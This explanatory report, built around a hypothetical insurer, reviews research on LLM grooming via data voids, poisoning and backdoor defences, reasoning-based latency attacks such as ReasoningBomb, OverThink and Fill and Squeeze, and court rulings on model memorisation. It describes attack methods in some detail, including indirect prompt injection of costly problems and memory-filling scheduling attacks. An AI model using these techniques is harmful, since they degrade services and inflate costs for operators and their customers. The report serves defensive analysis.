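Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda website, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of these used the link to support the falsehood. Many of the others called the claim unverified, but about a third of them presented the website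 as one side of conflicting reports, which could make it seem more credible than it is.

The researchers blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find little except propaganda. All 34 citations came in answers to very specific questions. Questions taken from NewsGuard produced 14, and questions that the researchers based on obscure Pravda stories produced 20. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have affected a broader range of questions.

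They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The last complaint seems to conflict with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists debunked claims separately, but outsiders cannot check whether it is correct without the scoring rules.

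Their own sample of 416 answers is smaller than it looks, because each question accounts for 32 of them, or 7.7 per cent, and a single question could therefore determine most of the overall result. The rate for Gemini was 13.5 per cent, well above the average. The researchers acknowledge that their study is preliminary, that they cannot rule out ordinary errors by the models, and that somebody might fill data voids deliberately. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation of chatbots and Russian state media, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. If they are, the two explanations would be compatible. An article in Riddle Russia also describes the findings as compatible, since both studies found problems with obscure subjects.

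The 33 and 5 per cent figures therefore measure different things. NewsGuard selected stories that the network had spread, while the academic study mixed such stories with well-known ones and used fewer chatbots. UTS (2025), an Australian university, later published a retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories, but its author calls the exercise anecdotal, so it does not resolve the difference.

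Neither set of figures shows that the network changed any model's weights. A chatbot that cites a current web page has normally found it through a live search, so the 34 citations are evidence about retrieval. The 21 false answers might have come from live search or from the model's training. Researchers could separate the two by asking the same questions with web search switched off. A stronger test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the network's articles.

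The remedy depends on whether the harmful content is in the model itself or in the material it reads. A provider can block a website from its search tool immediately, but cannot remove what a model has learned from that website without further training. Replacing a model, however, does not remove hostile instructions stored in the memory or documents around it, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains.

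The insurer could itself be the subject of a data void. If newspapers and consumer websites have never described its policy terms in detail, a few false pages could dominate a search about them. A competitor or fraudster could then make a chatbot with web search generate the false statement that the insurer refuses burst pipe claims, without having to publish millions of articles.

### Which checks would warn the insurer

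A digital signature would have exposed the PoisonGPT model if the user had checked for the right publisher. The publisher signs the weights file's checksum with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the publisher signed that file. If even one weight has changed, the check fails. But a valid signature from "EleuterAI" would prove only that "EleuterAI" had published the file. The insurer should get the public key from a source it already trusts, not from the download page. The check takes seconds and doesn't affect the model's answers. The insurer can't run it if it reaches the model only through an API, because it never receives the file.

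A signature also does not show what data a model was trained on. Huynh and Hardouin argued for stronger provenance in the form of a cryptographic record that ties a model to its training data and code. Outsiders cannot confirm that link by repeating the training, because it is expensive and small differences between machines lead to different weights. Even a perfect record would not have warned anybody about the 250 documents, because they were part of the data that the developers really used. If somebody later discovered the poison, the record would help identify which models had learned from it.

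Developers can filter the data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a language model for European languages, says that its developers excluded websites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. Blocking a website is easy and reliable once somebody has identified it. However, the Pravda network mostly republishes material from other pro-Kremlin sources, so the same falsehoods may remain in the data from other websites. Excluding sources too broadly also removes legitimate text, which is a particular problem for languages with little of it.

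Filters that look for suspicious text would probably catch many documents full of random tokens, but it would be much harder for them to detect the ordinary prose that worked best as poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments. An imperfect filter could still stop an attack. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents were too few, and a filter that removed 60 per cent of 250 documents would leave only that many. But an attacker who expected this could publish 625 documents, and 250 would get through.

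The insurer cannot filter its provider's data, but it can control its own fine-tuning set. The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the set, so the insurer should limit each garage, solicitor or repair firm to a fixed number of documents. A limit of 1 per cent per firm would allow ten documents in a set of 1,000 but 1,000 in a set of 100,000, which would have been enough for most of the backdoors described above. With a low fixed limit, the model will learn less about the firms that handle most of the work, and the limit fails if an attacker controls several firms.

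The insurer's fixed set of questions, which it already needs for checking updates to the base model, is also the most useful test for planted falsehoods, and general benchmarks can't replace it. Staff should write the correct answers from the policy documents and medical references, without using the model, and ask each question in several forms. They should also ask each question many times, because a model may give a false answer only occasionally. If it does so one time in ten, asking once will miss the error 90 per cent of the time, while asking 30 times will miss it 4 per cent of the time. Running the set once with retrieval on and once with it off shows whether a wrong answer depends on a retrieved document or comes from the model itself, but not whether an attacker or an ordinary error put it there.

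No such test can be expected to find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, because the poisoned models behaved normally without it and there are far too many possible phrases to try. The insurer would have to catch the behaviour when it happens. A simple program can recognise gibberish and transfer the customer to a member of staff, so that she is delayed but still gets help (attacks that overload the service are a separate problem). To catch wrong statements about cover, the insurer can adapt the knowledge-graph idea by keeping a table of which events each policy covers. If the assistant writes that a customer's household policy includes flood damage, a program can check this against the table before she sees the answer.

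The following table shows when each check would warn the insurer.

| Check | Altered copy of a model | Falsehood learned in training | Backdoor with a secret trigger | False document in the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the publisher's signature | Yes | No | Only if somebody added it after signing | No |
| Fixed factual questions | If they cover the altered fact | If they cover the falsehood | No | If a question retrieves the document |
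| Comparing answers with a table of cover | For statements about cover | For statements about cover | If it makes the model misstate cover | For statements about cover |

Comparing answers with the table of cover protects against the widest range of attacks, but only for facts the insurer has written down in a form a program can check. It will sometimes block a correct answer because the program misreads the wording, and staff must then handle the question. For medical facts in travel insurance, the insurer would need to license a database or let the assistant quote only from approved documents. The insurer should also keep the public assistant from searching the open web. Customers would lose answers about current events, which they can find elsewhere, but a stranger's website could no longer supply answers about their policy.

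## Prompts that exhaust a model service

An attacker who can only ask questions, or leave a document where the model will read it, may still be able to make a service slow, expensive or unavailable. Such an attack does not depend on the training data, unlike a flood of deletion requests that delays a provider's updates or the gibberish backdoor that spoils a model's answers. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts latency attacks with conventional denial of service, which floods a system with traffic. A latency attack makes each request use an unusual amount of computation. It can therefore pass a limit on the number or size of requests, and a check on the quality of the answers will not reveal it if they stay correct.

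### Why some answers cost more than others

A language model generates an answer one token at a time and has to run again for each token. Nobody knows in advance how many tokens the answer will take. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the provider's average cost per token. The formula is rough, because a server can process the tokens of a question together but must generate those of the answer in sequence, and each step gets slower as the text grows.

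The number of reasoning tokens varies most. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and it writes more when a problem is hard for it. People are poor judges of which problems those are. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) found in *OverThink* that three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on Sudoku puzzles and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Providers often hide this working, so a customer who receives a one-sentence answer cannot see that thousands of tokens went into it.

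A long answer also takes up memory. For every token so far, the server stores numbers called keys and values, which the model needs to generate the next token. The size of this store, the KV cache, is

2 × tokens × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model with 36 layers, eight key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key and value, and two bytes per number needs 147,456 bytes of memory for each token. An answer of 32,000 tokens takes up about 4.7 gigabytes, so five such answers nearly fill the 25 gigabytes that a graphics card might have free after loading the model. The server normally runs many people's requests on the same card, so one user's long answer leaves less memory for everyone else.

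### Short prompts that cause long reasoning

ReasoningBomb, published by Liu and colleagues in February 2026, trains a small language model to write short, ordinary-looking puzzles meant to make a target model reason for as long as possible. The paper assumes the attacker has a normal subscription, which charges a fixed fee and limits the number of messages but not the computation behind each one.

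They tested the puzzles on ten models, eight of which reason before answering. The table gives the average number of tokens in a response, including any reasoning. The short factual questions come from a test called SimpleQA, and the maths problems from AIME 2024, an American competition. The attack prompts could be at most 256 tokens long.

| Model | Short factual questions | Competition maths | Attack prompts |
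|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | 195 | 3,738 | 4,148 |
| Kimi K2 (no reasoning) | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 947 | 17,760 | 30,924 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4,464 | 23,191 | 28,537 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1,328 | 17,104 | 22,597 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
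| Gemini 3 Pro | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The attack prompts made the target model generate about 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions did, but only 1.6 times as many as the maths problems. Much of the danger therefore comes from the target model's ability to reason at length, and a customer with a hard problem can put nearly as much load on the service as an attacker. The small model's special training made its puzzles more effective, but by less than the headline figure suggests. Without that training, its puzzles still led to an average of 12,201 or 13,904 tokens, depending on whether it reasoned while writing them.

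The results for the three commercial models, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, are less certain than the rest. To avoid burdening the companies' services, the researchers tested them on only a tenth of the prompts (15 attack prompts and three maths problems). GPT-5 ran at its medium reasoning setting, which may partly explain its low figures.

The study also reports that the attack produced 286.7 tokens per prompt token. That ratio comes from a version with prompts of about 60 tokens, which produced an average of 17,096 tokens. The prompts used for the 18,759 figure were about three times as long and had a ratio of 104.

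### The attackers' share of computing time

Suppose a normal request costs one unit of work and an attack request costs k units. If attackers send a share f of all requests, then their share of the work is

fk ÷ (1 − f + fk)

Liu and colleagues say that their prompts produce 6.3 to 6.9 times as many tokens as benign ones. If k, the work per attack request relative to a benign one, is 6.5, attackers who send 10 per cent of requests account for 0.65 ÷ 1.55, or 42 per cent, of the work. In the researchers' server simulation, however, attack requests made up 10 per cent of the total but took 64.3 per cent of computing time. That share implies a k of (0.643 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.357), or about 16.

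The two values of k differ because they assume different lengths for a normal request. The lower one fits an average of the factual questions, at 1,158 tokens, and a harder reasoning test called SimpleBench, at 4,267. The midpoint is about 2,713, and 18,759 ÷ 2,713 is 6.9. The simulation used only the factual questions as normal traffic, and 18,759 ÷ 1,158 is 16.2. The 64.3 per cent figure therefore describes a service whose customers ask short, easy questions, such as the insurer's website assistant. Attackers would take a smaller share of a mathematics assistant, because its honest customers already use many tokens.

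Liu and colleagues ran the simulation with four limits on response length. The table shows the results when 10 per cent of requests were malicious. The last column is the value of k that the formula implies.

| Longest response allowed | Normal requests per minute, no attack | Normal requests per minute, under attack | Attackers' share of time | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% | 3.4 |
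| 8,192 tokens | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% | 6.8 |
| 16,384 tokens | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% | 12.0 |
| 32,768 tokens | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% | 16.2 |

At the highest limit, normal users' throughput fell by 49.8 per cent. This does not quite agree with attackers taking 64.3 per cent of the server's time. The simulated server handled one request at a time, so normal users should have lost 64.3 per cent of their throughput. Both figures can be right only if a normal request took about 7.0 seconds in the run without an attack and 5.0 seconds in the run with one.

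Chance may explain the difference, because the simulation drew on only 100 normal questions and ten attack prompts. Even without an attack, the server answered more normal questions with the 32,768-token limit than with the 16,384-token one, although a higher limit can only make answers longer. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the broad effect is too large to be explained by this much noise.

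### Costly problems hidden in documents

Kumar and colleagues instead use indirect prompt injection, hiding a distracting problem in a web page, email or code file. The model works through the problem, then answers the user's real question correctly without mentioning it, so the user sees only a slower reply.

Reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and by up to 13 times on FreshQA, which asks about facts that change. Images with distracting problems increased reasoning by at most 2.7 times. In coding agents, which read many files and work in repeated steps, the increase reached 17 times. Each increase is relative to the model's usual reasoning on the same question, so a 46-fold rise on an easy question may add fewer tokens than a tenfold rise on a hard one.

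In Liu and colleagues' tests on ten models, OverThink caused an average of 7,928 output tokens, less than half as many as their own attack, ReasoningBomb. They also criticise OverThink's long inputs, which averaged 1,355 tokens and produced only about six output tokens per input token. That objection is fair if the attacker has to send the text each time. But OverThink was designed for a setting in which the attacker publishes a page once, and every user whose question retrieves it triggers the extra work. The attacker needs no account, and a limit on requests per account would restrict the users instead. On GPT-5, OverThink also caused more output tokens than ReasoningBomb, 11,301 against 6,783.

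*CODE* (2026) extends this idea by planting documents in a retrieval store that contradict one another, which makes the model reason through the contradictions. The insurer's public assistant is fairly safe from both attacks if it reads only approved policy documents. An assistant that summarises incoming claims is more exposed, because a garage or a claimant can put anything in an attachment. The handler would still get a correct summary, so the insurer would notice the extra cost only when it saw its bill.

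### Attacking the serving software

ReasoningBomb's simulated server made every request wait for the one before it. Real services rarely work like that, and Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that the difference matters a great deal. Modern serving software uses continuous batching, which generates one token for each of many requests, then the next token for each, and starts the next request in the queue as soon as any request finishes. One very long answer occupies one place in the batch, while short requests keep passing through the others.

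If the server has B places and enough free memory, Wang and colleagues show that one attack request adds on average no more than

time to process the attacker's prompt ÷ B

to another user's wait for a first token. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to process, this is 6.25 milliseconds, however long the attacker's answer becomes. In a test on Qwen3-8B, half to three quarters of requests came from an earlier attack that produces very long answers. Other users waited only 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for a first token, and each later token took about 7 per cent longer.

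The protection fails when the shared memory fills up. The server tested by Wang and colleagues admits requests strictly in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits too, including those that would fit. When running requests need more memory than the card has, the server has to interrupt one, discard its stored keys and values, and recompute them later. An attacker who keeps the memory close to full can trigger these interruptions with small requests, each of which uses far more of the server's resources than the attacker's.

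Their attack, Fill and Squeeze, does both. It estimates how full the memory is from the delays between tokens in the answers the attacker receives. The table compares the average wait for a first token, in seconds, under the version that uses plain-text prompts and under two earlier attacks that only lengthen answers.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
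| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

A wait of 98 seconds is an outage for most purposes, and the attack on Gemma cost $0.67 at the token prices the researchers assumed. The table also weakens their claim that attacks on the model itself are largely ineffective. ExtendAttack raised the wait on Gemma about 80-fold, and it did more damage than Fill and Squeeze on the DeepSeek model. The server interrupted requests 3,179 times during the ExtendAttack run on Gemma, so the long answers had evidently filled the memory even though ExtendAttack doesn't track memory use. Producing long answers and filling the memory are therefore two stages of the same attack, and Fill and Squeeze mainly improves the timing.

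Wang and colleagues did not test ReasoningBomb. Their objection applies more to the delay in ReasoningBomb's simulation than to the cost, because a provider that processes requests in parallel still has to generate all the attackers' tokens.

The evidence for Fill and Squeeze comes from one machine with eight graphics cards, running vLLM, a widely used serving program, on its default settings. The researchers did not attack a working service, but they passively observed a commercial deployment. Their method of estimating memory use was less accurate there, choosing the right band 68 per cent of the time when requests went to either of two commercial servers, compared with 87 per cent on the test machine.

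They also replayed records of real traffic and found that the attack cost about 40 per cent less at busy times, because honest users had already filled much of the memory. An attack on the insurer's service would therefore cost least when many customers are using it, such as the day after a storm.

### Slowness, outages and runaway bills

A large increase in computation does not always harm the business. Gu and colleagues say the outcome depends on how much spare time the system has, whether a limit cuts the work short, whether delays build up in a queue, which resources users share, and what happens when an answer comes late. Suppose the insurer's assistant normally replies in four seconds and its website times out after 30. An attack that makes replies five times slower annoys customers, who wait 20 seconds, but if replies are 16 times slower, they take 64 seconds and nobody receives one.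 If the website times out without cancelling the request, the insurer also pays for an answer that no customer will see.

A slow assistant mostly affects customers, who wait longer, but it also affects the insurer when they telephone instead. In an outage, the insurer must find staff to handle the claims that the assistant would have taken. The provider may owe the insurer compensation, depending on their contract.

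The billing arrangement determines who pays for an attack. Under a flat subscription, the case Liu and colleagues consider, the provider pays the extra cost. The insurer's assistant is free to customers, but the insurer pays its provider by the token, so the insurer pays for an attack through the website. If the insurer ran the model on its own machines, an attack would not increase its token bill, but the insurer would run out of capacity sooner.

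The bill depends heavily on the price per output token. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, 2,000 normal questions a day would cost about $23, and 2,000 attack questions about $375. An insurer could afford that for a week. Kumar and colleagues put the price of GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, at $270 per million output tokens. At that price, the same attack would cost about $10,000 a day if the model reasoned for as long as the average in the ReasoningBomb tests.

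In the best-known case of an AI company reporting an attack on its availability, DeepSeek said on 27 January 2025 that it was temporarily limiting new registrations because of large-scale malicious attacks on its services. The Chinese company had just released the reasoning model R1. Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek did not describe the method, so its statement is not evidence that anyone used reasoning prompts. The attacks could also have been a conventional flood of traffic.

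DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, so some of the strain probably came from people who wanted to try it. Services also fail because of software errors, faulty updates and ordinary surges in demand, which look the same as an attack to a customer. The insurer can tell them apart only if it records the tokens used for each answer as well as the number of requests. A surge raises requests and total tokens together, while a latency attack raises the tokens per request.

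### Limits and their cost to honest users

The simplest defence is to cap the length of responses. The formula for the attackers' share can be used to set the cap. To keep attackers who send 10 per cent of requests below 25 per cent of the work, k must not exceed 3, so if normal answers average 1,158 tokens, the cap should be about 3,500. The simulation gave a similar result, with a cap of 4,096 tokens holding the attackers to 27.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that Fill and Squeeze did not increase the wait on Llama 3.1 8B, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens and tended to finish early.

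The cap must cover the model's reasoning as well as its visible answer. A rule that replies must be under 200 words still allows 30,000 tokens of reasoning first. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a resource-intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it, and this rule is of the second kind.

A cap of 3,500 tokens would do little harm on the insurer's website, where most questions are about cover and excesses. It would be unworkable for a mathematics service, because the average competition problem took nearly 12,000 tokens. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning may return nothing, and the insurer still pays for the tokens. Wang and colleagues doubt that strict caps can last, because customers increasingly want models to work on whole books and large programs.

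The insurer could also send routine questions to a model that does not reason. In the ReasoningBomb tests, the two non-reasoning models averaged 2,688 and 4,148 tokens on the attack prompts, while most of the others averaged more than 20,000. Using such a model lowers the bill but gives worse answers to complicated questions. It does not necessarily reduce the attackers' share of the work, because normal answers become shorter too.

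Filters that try to recognise attack prompts did badly. Liu and colleagues combined a test for unnatural wording with a judgement by GPT-4o, and caught 0.2 per cent of their attack prompts. When GPT-4o instead checked the first 2,000 tokens of each response, it flagged 1.3 per cent of the attacks and 1.1 per cent of ordinary maths problems, so it could hardly distinguish them. A purpose-built detector might do better, but attackers' puzzles are similar to the hard questions that customers ask.

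Per-user budgets avoid that judgement. If the insurer allows each logged-in customer 30,000 tokens a day, then at $10 per million tokens one account can cost it at most 30 cents a day. Someone with a complicated claim may run out and have to telephone. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could still cost the insurer $300 a day, so the budget works best when opening an account requires a real policy number. Without a login, the website can track usage only by browser or internet address. Attackers can change both, and colleagues in one office may share an address.

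A limit on total spending is riskier. It protects the insurer from a very large bill, but an attacker who uses up the month's allowance by the tenth causes a three-week outage. An alert at half the expected amount, followed by a switch to a cheaper model, would keep the assistant running while staff investigate.

Only the server's operator can change its scheduling. Letting small requests go ahead of a large one that does not fit in memory would remove most of the long waits that Fill and Squeeze causes, but people with long documents might then wait indefinitely while short questions pass them. The server could also interrupt whichever request uses the most memory. This would often be the attacker's, but it would sometimes be a legitimate request, such as one from a lawyer submitting a 300-page contract. A memory quota for each customer organisation stops any one of them from filling the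 server, provided an attacker cannot register as several organisations.

Adding hardware is also an effective defense. Wang and colleagues found that an attack of fixed strength no longer succeeded when they spread the model over all eight of their graphics cards. However, the provider would have to pay for that capacity all year and would presumably pass the cost on to customers.

A second provider protects the insurer if the first goes down, whether because of an attack or a fault. The insurer's adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, so the insurer would need to train and test another. It would also have to give a second company access to customers' questions. Customers might get differently worded answers on the day of the switch. If the insurer's own assistant is the target, automatic switching sends the attack to the second provider too, and the insurer pays both. It can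 avoid this by sending each provider a simple test question every minute and switching only when the first provider fails to answer. When neither provider answers, the website needs a claims form and a telephone number that do not depend on a model.

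## Copyright and privacy rulings on data a model can reproduce

A court or regulator can also make a model unavailable by ordering its provider to change or withdraw it. Evidence that the model reproduces a protected text or somebody's personal details can lead to such an order. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London disagreed on whether a model's weights were a copy of works used to train it. Both cases were against the companies behind the models, but a firm that only licenses a model may also face some of the consequences.

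### The song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA is a German organisation that licenses music for songwriters and publishers. It sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

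GEMA's lawyers used simple prompts, asking the chatbot for a song's lyrics by title, or for the chorus and then the first and second verses. The chatbot answered without searching the web. For GPT-4o, the lawyers used custom versions of the chatbot instructed to act as an expert who knew all song lyrics. The answers changed some words, but the songs were clearly recognisable.

OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by giving the custom chatbots that role. To show how a user can steer a model, it submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose short answers, when joined, formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle supported GEMA because it was so unlike a plain request for a song's lyrics.

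Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics. The court therefore only had to rule out a chance match, which it did because the lyrics were long and complex. It did not ask for a comparison with similar texts outside the training data. Skipping this comparison is reasonable for a whole song but would be risky for a standard sentence from a claims letter.

### Why the court treated the weights as copies

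Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or indirectly. OpenAI said its models store no training texts and only reflect statistical relationships between words. The court replied that the lyrics were fixed in the weights if the model could generate them recognisably, whatever the mechanism. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy of a song even though compression discards part of the sound. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights a lyric was, because some JPEG files also scatter an image's information.

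The lyrics were also perceptible, since anyone could read them on a screen after asking a simple question. The court added that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights, and acknowledged that a legal commentary disagrees. This could matter for books such as *The Da Vinci Code*, more than half of which appears to be memorised in Llama 3.1 70B but too improbable for an attacker to sample. Under the court's reasoning, that text might also be an unlawful copy, and limiting queries would not change this. The court did not have to decide such a case, because the lyrics were easy to obtain.

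OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while a developer assembles its training data, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the model, because they serve no further analysis. The court concluded that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation. It also found that researchers have no complete solution to memorisation, so its conclusion would expose almost any developer that trains a large model on protected works without a licence to liability.

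The court held that the chatbot's answers were a separate infringement and that OpenAI, as the operator, was responsible for them. A user who provokes an output can become responsible for it instead, but not by asking simple questions. A provider might therefore have a better defence if somebody circumvented its safeguards to extract a book, though that defence would apply only to the output and not to the copy in the weights.

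### The order, the appeal and a second ruling

The court prohibited OpenAI from copying the lyrics in its models, as it had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and from reproducing them in a chatbot's answers without GEMA's consent. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI must also disclose how much it used the lyrics and what revenue it earned from them, and pay damages, which the court did not quantify. The court rejected GEMA's claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

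The judgment is not final. OpenAI has appealed, arguing that the court misunderstood how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). HLC's case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce the two prohibitions if it provides security of €200,000 for each, which would protect OpenAI if the appeal succeeds.

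On 31 July 2026 the Munich court also ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI model generates music. The order prohibits Suno from copying five musical works and the chorus of a sixth in the United States to train such a model (LG München I, 2026). *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. The court again found that memorisation in the model was copying. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

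The Suno judgment extends the first ruling's reasoning from lyrics to music. It only weakly supports that ruling, because the case numbers show that the same chamber decided both cases. A higher court could reject the reasoning in both.

### The London ruling on Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures for training, but its witnesses gave convincing evidence that the training took place on servers outside the United Kingdom, and Getty dropped its claim about training, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. Getty also dropped its claim about the model's output, saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question.

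The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in copies that somebody else made unlawfully. Getty argued that the model weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the United Kingdom. It did not try to prove that the weights contained any of its pictures. According to Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), Getty considered it enough that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had made them there.

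The High Court accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file of weights, but held that it must still be a copy. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Stable Diffusion's weights had, on the evidence, never contained or stored Getty's pictures. According to passages quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the fact that Stability had copied the pictures while making the model was not enough to make the model an infringing copy.

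The Freelance says that the Munich court directly contradicted this ruling in the Suno case. The two courts described models differently, but they also had different evidence. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could reproduce particular lyrics, whereas Getty did not claim that the weights held particular pictures. No English court has yet decided whether weights contain a copy when memorisation is proven, but a judge might find that they do, especially since English law counts storage of a work in any medium as reproduction.

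Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The judge who granted permission said the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the appeal, which was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026.

If Getty wins, a firm's legal risk could depend on how it obtains its model. Stability brings the weights into the United Kingdom only for the downloadable version, while the web version runs on servers abroad. Taylor Wessing (2026) therefore expects that the web version would not infringe, which would let Stability avoid the ruling. A British insurer that downloaded the weights could face more legal risk than one that used the same model through an API. Under English law, a business that imports an infringing copy is liable only if it knows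 or has reason to believe that the copy infringes, but a widely reported judgment could make ignorance hard to claim.

### What American authors had not shown

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on the use of books for training, in cases with little or no evidence of extraction. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the authors who sued did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated copies.

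In Kadrey v. Meta, tests designed to make Llama repeat the authors' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. Judge Vince Chhabria considered this too little to matter. He ruled for Meta mainly because the authors had not presented good evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned that his decision did not make training on copyrighted books lawful in general.

Neither judge had the later extraction results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book a few months after the Bartz ruling. Ta-Nehisi Coates was one of the authors who sued Meta, and Cooper and colleagues later found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised part of one of his books. That evidence would not necessarily have changed the result, because much of the memorised text might be impossible to extract in practice. But a ruling that authors did not prove extraction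 does not show that a model cannot reproduce their work, and authors with better evidence could bring a stronger case.

### When a model contains personal data

In privacy law, the first question is whether a model's weights contain personal data, because if they do not, the GDPR does not apply to them and nobody can use it to demand their erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered this question at the Irish authority's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because such data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that regulators must decide case by case.

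A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used in training, there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the available technology, the cost and time required, and any additional information an attacker may have.

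This is a strict test for the insurer's fine-tuned model. Suppose the insurer trains on 10,000 claims files and its own tests recover medical details from 20 of them. The rate is 0.2 per cent, but for those 20 claimants the likelihood of extraction is clearly not insignificant. The insurer must also consider an attacker who has a redacted letter, since surrounding text made email addresses much easier to recover in the Enron experiments. It also cannot rely on its website returning only text, because the EDPB expects regulators to consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure as well.

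The EDPB's opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts. It leaves the meaning of "insignificant" open to disagreement and sets no threshold for the extraction rate or number of queries. The extraction tests and matched comparisons that the insurer needs for security would also be useful evidence for a regulator, though not proof of anonymity.

### What the right to erasure leaves open

When an organisation processes personal data unlawfully, people can ask it to delete their data, subject to the GDPR's conditions, and a regulator can order deletion without such a request. This includes personal data in a claims letter in a training folder. The EDPB does not explain how to delete one person's data from a model's weights. It mentions output filters and unlearning among the measures that can reduce the effect on people, but does not say that either would satisfy a valid deletion request.

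A filter alone may not be enough if the model is not anonymous. Retraining a large model could be disproportionate if one person's details are hard to extract. Nobody has settled how complete approximate unlearning must be. The insurer can avoid much of this uncertainty for its own adapter by retraining it.

If regulators find that a developer broke the law, they can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is not possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and a regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

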